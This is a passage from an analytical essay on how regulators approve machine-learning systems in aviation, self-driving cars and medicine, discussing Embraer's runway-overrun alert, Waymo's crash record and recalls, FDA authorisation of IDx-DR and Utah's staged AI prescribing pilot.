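Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerts as a likely first application, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. The first public milestone came instead from Brazil, whose regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft on 29 December 2025. ANAC had issued it for the approval of an Embraer alerting system.

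The system warns pilots when the aircraft may be unable to stop on the runway. According to ANAC, it uses multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network. Embraer chose them because they calculate quickly and need little memory. The weights are frozen. The system is at AI Level 1, so it cannot operate the brakes or other controls.

In July 2026, EASA certified Embraer's runway-overrun alert for the E-Jet E2 family (de Vries, *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*, 2026). The system recalculates the stopping distance throughout the final approach and after touchdown. Its inputs are speed, weight, flap setting, braking capacity and runway condition (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*, 2026). If the remaining distance looks too short, the crew can climb away before touchdown or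 adjust their braking afterwards.

This was probably EASA's first approval of a learned component on an aircraft, more than six months later than expected. The evidence is indirect because neither report mentions neural networks and ANAC's announcement does not name the aircraft. But ANAC's *Operational Suitability Data (OSD)* (2025), a document on crew training, lists a runway-overrun alert for the ERJ 190-300 and 190-400. These are the official names of the two E2 models.

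The reports also omit EASA's terms. Until its rules are final, EASA can use the objectives in its concept papers to set conditions for individual projects. It already has a special condition for machine learning that requires following its Level 1 guidance. The Brazilian terms, which require the networks to be frozen and only to warn the pilot, would fit that guidance.

Embraer's alert and the Collins function resemble collision avoidance more than runway detection. Both take a limited number of measured inputs, and engineers can calculate the right answer in other ways. Manufacturers have also offered automated runway-awareness tools for years, so the function does not require a deep network. For such components, premise 3 is false, and verifiers may be able to prove useful properties of the networks, in which case premise 4 would not hold either.

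Other applicants want to use networks for tasks that have no known formula. At the panel that Evans describes, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation said that its automated flight system uses machine learning for only three functions: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Conventional methods handle everything else. Durand thinks it is hard but manageable to prove that training data represent all the weather, light and geometry an aircraft will meet. Approving one of these functions would be a much harder test of learning assurance than the cases so far.

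### What replaces the trace from requirements to code

Careful development is good evidence that ordinary software is safe, partly because reviewers can trace requirements to code and back. Collins Aerospace (2023) calls the usual traceability objectives irrelevant for machine learning, and the committee writing ED-324 agrees that a machine-produced design is not directly traceable to functional needs. A team could therefore complete every step of the W-shaped development process and still train a network that mistakes a wet road for a runway.

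EASA accepts that developers may be unable to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. It asks them instead to trace each version of the model back through its training run to the data. Once somebody discovers that the detector reacts to wet roads, engineers can search the records for mislabelled images, correct them and retrain the network. In ordinary software, tracing and coverage can also reveal an unrequested function before it causes a failure, but the data records offer no equivalent.

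The committee's main reply is to judge the model by its performance. In its slides, the committee treats safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. Yet it also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A detector allowed to miss up to 1% of runways would then count as correct if it missed nine in a thousand. Under DO-178C, correct software satisfies all its requirements, and developers have to investigate every failed test.

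The process is still useful for a network that certainly makes errors, because it supports the belief that the measured error rate is right, rather than the belief that the program has no dangerous errors, as in ordinary software. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of its test images, but a third of the test images are near-copies of training images, and it makes no mistakes on these. Its miss rate on new images is then 0.75%. A reviewer can find this fault from complete data records, but not from the test score alone.

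Learning assurance can therefore make a measured error rate more believable, but it cannot reduce that rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion. A limit at Level C is consistent with this. To approve learned components above Level C, regulators would need reason to believe that good data and training remove almost all dangerous errors, and the components' service record is still too short to provide it.

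EASA wants to build such a record. Applicants must plan to record data during operation to monitor the component and help accident investigators. EASA told Halldale that operators would monitor performance continuously, while developers would retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled change process. It is also unclear how much of the old record still counts after each update. Durand called safe updating "the next big question" for the industry.

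### Pilots and the black box

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects any black-box system for safety-critical use. In its comments to Halldale, it defines these as systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, with people as the only decision-makers. It also warns that an AI system may give invented answers outside its operational design domain without alerting the user.

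Taken literally, this would exclude almost every deep network, even a frozen one that only gives advice. Engineers can record a network's inputs and repeat its calculation exactly, but they usually cannot say why a particular weight has its value. The association's demand for equal standards is easier to meet. EASA says AI cannot lower safety expectations, and by initially refusing learned components at Levels A and B, it treats them more strictly than conventional ones.

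EASA asks for explainability, a more modest demand. Developers and investigators need enough technical information to find the causes of errors, and pilots need to understand an output well enough to use it. For a runway-overrun alert, a display could show the predicted stopping distance beside the remaining runway length. Pilots could then understand the warning and judge whether it made sense without knowing anything about the model's weights.

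This kind of explanation is harder to provide for a neural network that processes camera images. A heat map can show which parts of an image most influenced the answer, such as the runway edges, but the pilot cannot learn from it whether the network would find the same edges under snow. Where developers cannot gain full insight into a network, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association would keep such a network out of safety-critical systems.

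## Approval on a measured record in road vehicles and medicine

Robotaxis carry passengers through several US cities, and clinics use deep networks to screen for disease, although nobody has proved how these networks will behave. Under Premise 2, certification requires evidence in proportion to the harm a failure could cause. Road and medical regulators accept that principle, but they tend to compare a product with human drivers or current care instead of applying aviation's failure-rate ceilings. A company can often realistically collect enough data to make that comparison.

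### Safety cases and the road standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim might be that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and support each one with test results, analyses or driving data. DO-178C lists objectives for developers to meet, but in a safety case developers choose the evidence themselves and defend it. They can therefore argue that a system is safe even if it includes a neural network whose weights nobody can trace to requirements.

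ISO 21448 is one of three standards that guide the argument. Bensalem and colleagues link it to hazards from limited performance or an incomplete specification. Under this standard, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make the known hazardous scenarios safer by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they test to find unknown ones.

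ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on data, training and how to argue that a learned component's remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, covers the safety case for an entire self-driving vehicle. It lists hazards that the safety case must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also calls for developers to choose indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in service, if one of their claims is false.

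The United Nations' forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and a plan for monitoring the vehicles after release. Auditors must also check the manufacturer's safety management, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

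Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft of these rules contained no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, regards the rules as a beginning and not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

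### Safer than which driver

Human driving is the obvious standard for reasonable risk, but the average crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a higher standard by requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas to measure their effect on current road safety. In other research, it uses a model of a sober driver who is always watching the road. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

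A RAND Corporation study cited by Waymo supports the lower bar. It compared releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than average drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, early release prevented more harm across the whole population. But a careful driver who switches to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver may be taking a greater risk than before.

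A new system has no record, so the decision to release it has to rest on other grounds. Waymo says it makes that decision through its safety case and later checks it against crash data. The US government does not approve vehicles before sale. States such as California issue permits for driverless operation, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls. A good record therefore supports letting a service continue and grow more than it supports letting it start.

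### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. The crash counts are approximate and are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected human crashes | Reduction |
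|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. The company leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison depends heavily on location, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local human rate but would be only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

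About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The correction therefore explains little of the difference, and the other two comparisons do not use it.

Chance does not explain the difference either. Based on 183 injury crashes, Waymo's underlying rate is probably between about 0.6 and 0.8 per million miles, far below 3.77.

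The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently analysed a smaller set of crashes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report far more minor incidents than people do, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only those crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its mileage there was small.

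The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study is limited because Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study period, and 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police happen there. IIHS warns that US crash reporting is too weak to monitor a large expansion. Companies do not have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

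### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects further objections from independent researchers. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison, which partly addresses this objection, but fast city roads may still make up a larger share of human mileage than of Waymo's.

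Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who led the drafting of UL 4600, notes that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without a passenger. This must lower the injury rate somewhat, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. The lack of passengers also doesn't protect pedestrians, and Waymo's cars were in only 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers.

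Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that remote staff help Waymo's cars in difficult situations and may affect the crash figures. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The figures can be correct even if Cummings is right, but they measure the whole service, including several kinds of sensor, conventional software and remote staff. They can't show that Waymo's neural networks would be equally safe in another car without that support.

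None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries, though the same can't be said for deaths. Even if the human benchmark were twice the true human rate, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate.

### Deaths per mile and catastrophes per flight hour

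If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles, the 3/n rule would put their fatal crash rate at no more than about 1.1 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. Zipper reports that US drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. Even a perfect record would therefore only just show that the cars are no worse than average. At the average rate, there would have been between three and four deaths over the same distance, so the comparison depends on very few events.

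After about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this is a higher death rate per mile than that of average drivers. But two crashes over that distance are compatible with any true fatal-crash rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that extends from far below the human average to far above it.

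The comparison also mixes two units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles. The usual human death rate is calculated the first way, while counting every fatal crash that includes a Waymo gives a rate of the second kind. That count can include deaths only loosely connected to the Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports one in Dallas in August 2026, in which police said that a car hit a man and the impact caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

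Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman calculates in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, assuming that no software update adds a defect. He later estimated that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Waymo added about 16 million miles a month. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in about nine years, though a growing fleet would reach it sooner.

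To compare this with aviation, the human death rate has to be converted from miles to hours. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, 80 million miles take about 2.7 million hours:

30 / 80,000,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving

The death rate per hour of human driving is about 375 times aviation's ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. A robotaxi company could show that it matches the human rate with 8 million hours without a death, but would need 3 billion such hours to show that it meets the aviation ceiling. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles suggests a target between the two, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which would take 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate.

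The two figures behind the ratio of 375 use different units, so the ratio does not show that flying is 375 times as safe. The road figure counts individual deaths from every cause, including drunk driving. The aviation ceiling applies to one failure condition in one aircraft's systems, and a single event could kill 150 people. If all hundred assumed failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the total would be 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour, about a quarter of the road figure. At 150 deaths per catastrophe, the death rate would be much higher than the road figure.

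The ratio does show how much more operating experience an approval in aviation would need. Road crashes are also frequent enough to expose a problem early. Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a few million miles are enough to show that a robotaxi is much worse than they are. Airliners don't have minor crashes often enough for regulators to estimate the risk of a major one from them.

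### Failures that an average hides

A low average crash rate can conceal a condition in which the system is dangerous. Gizmodo describes a study in which automated vehicles generally had fewer accidents than human drivers, but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk. Suppose a robotaxi drives 5% of its miles at those times and crashes 5.25 times as often as people do, while its crash rate at other times is a fifth of theirs. If the human rate is the same all day, the robotaxi's average is:

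0.05 × 5.25 + 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45

It would have 55% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, and anyone who crossed the road at dusk would be in much greater danger.

Automated cars also fail in ways that people rarely do. Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which they crash or need human help are routine for people. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb instead of stopping. When a power cut darkened the city's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions.

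The most recent example is Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the risk of driving into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

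On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. The department called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market but continued rides on city streets.

Eight days later Waymo filed two recalls, which apparently cover all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed lanes and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three more on 9 November, after a software update meant to reduce the problem (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo is still working on a remedy and for now keeps its cars off freeways. The other recall concerns junctions where police direct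 traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from it, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

Stopped school buses are a similar problem. Waymo said it had fully deployed a correction by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

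Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents, and in its original recall filing it reported none from the school bus incidents. Such incidents therefore don't appear in its crash statistics. If a car drove past a school bus a hundred times when no child was crossing, its injury record would be perfect even though its behaviour was dangerous. The 82% figure also excludes freeways, so it couldn't have addressed California's concern. Before it reopens the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That request for evidence of specific behaviour is much closer to a conventional requirement than a comparison of averages is.

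### When an update voids the record

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after every major update. Waymo answers that it tests each major update before release, and that researchers routinely combine data from several versions, and even several manufacturers, when they study safety technology such as automatic braking.

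A reset would matter more for rare kinds of harm, such as deaths, than for common ones, such as injuries. If Waymo made a major update every three months, each version would drive about 48 million miles at the recent pace. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 6.2 per 100 million miles, five times the human average, so no version would last long enough to show that its rate is as low as that of human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 180 injury crashes and Waymo about 32, so the difference would still be clear.

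### How the FDA authorises learned devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices that use machine learning largely by clinical performance, meaning how often they are right about patients whose condition specialists have already established. Most reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route. Makers must document how they developed the software, but they don't have to explain the model's individual weights.

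In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It was the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and obtained usable results for 819. The device detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease, or 87.4%, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The targets set before the trial were 85% and 82.5%.

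IDx-DR therefore missed one sick patient in eight, and with only 198 such patients its true detection rate could be from about 82% to 91%. This was acceptable because many patients would otherwise go untested. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If half of 1,000 patients with the disease never saw a specialist, even a perfect specialist would find only 500 of them. IDx-DR would find about 870 if all 1,000 took the test at their family doctor's office. The disease usually progresses slowly, and patients with a negative result are due for another test in twelve months, so a later test may catch what the first one missed.

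The FDA also has a procedure for handling updates. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the planned changes, the data and tests the maker will use to check each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as long as each updated version passes the agreed tests. Any other significant change needs a new review.

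Under such a plan, the updated device keeps part of its old record and must re-establish the rest on tests that the regulator approved in advance. But these tests can miss small changes. In a test with 198 sick patients, chance alone typically moves the detection rate by two or three percentage points, so a fall from 87% to 84% could easily go unnoticed.

### Prescribing in stages

Utah is trying a more gradual form of approval. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens as cases accumulate:

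| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, while in the later stages a review can only find it afterwards. By the 3/n rule, 100 correct prescriptions in a row put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, and 500 put it at about 0.6%. A harmful mistake that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500.

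These guarantees would be weak for a powerful drug, but the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah has limited the possible harm enough that a few hundred cases are meaningful evidence. This is consistent with premise 2, since the state asks for little evidence when the possible harm is small. Utah also lets another company's AI handle nearly 200 common medicines, but only to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, not to issue new ones.

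### Who bears the risk while the record grows

Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians near a robotaxi have not agreed to take part. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the objection that a drug company could not avoid the rules on trials by arguing that some patients would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

Supervised testing reduces this risk. Waymo still drives on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, much as a physician approves Nolla's first prescriptions. But a record from supervised driving reflects how the car and the supervisor perform together, so the public still faces some risk when the car starts driving without a supervisor.

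On the roads, that risk is limited enough that a regulator might accept it. Showing that a robotaxi matches the average human death rate takes about 240 million miles without a death, a distance over which average drivers would cause three. If the robotaxi were actually twice as dangerous, it would cause about six, and the higher rate of injuries would probably reveal this long before then. A regulator could also restrict the service within days, as California did. In aviation, the same experiment could run for years without any sign of trouble. A landing network that caused a catastrophe once in ten million flight hours would exceed the permitted rate a hundredfold, yet a fleet of a hundred aircraft would fly for about 33 years on average before the first crash, which could kill everyone on board.
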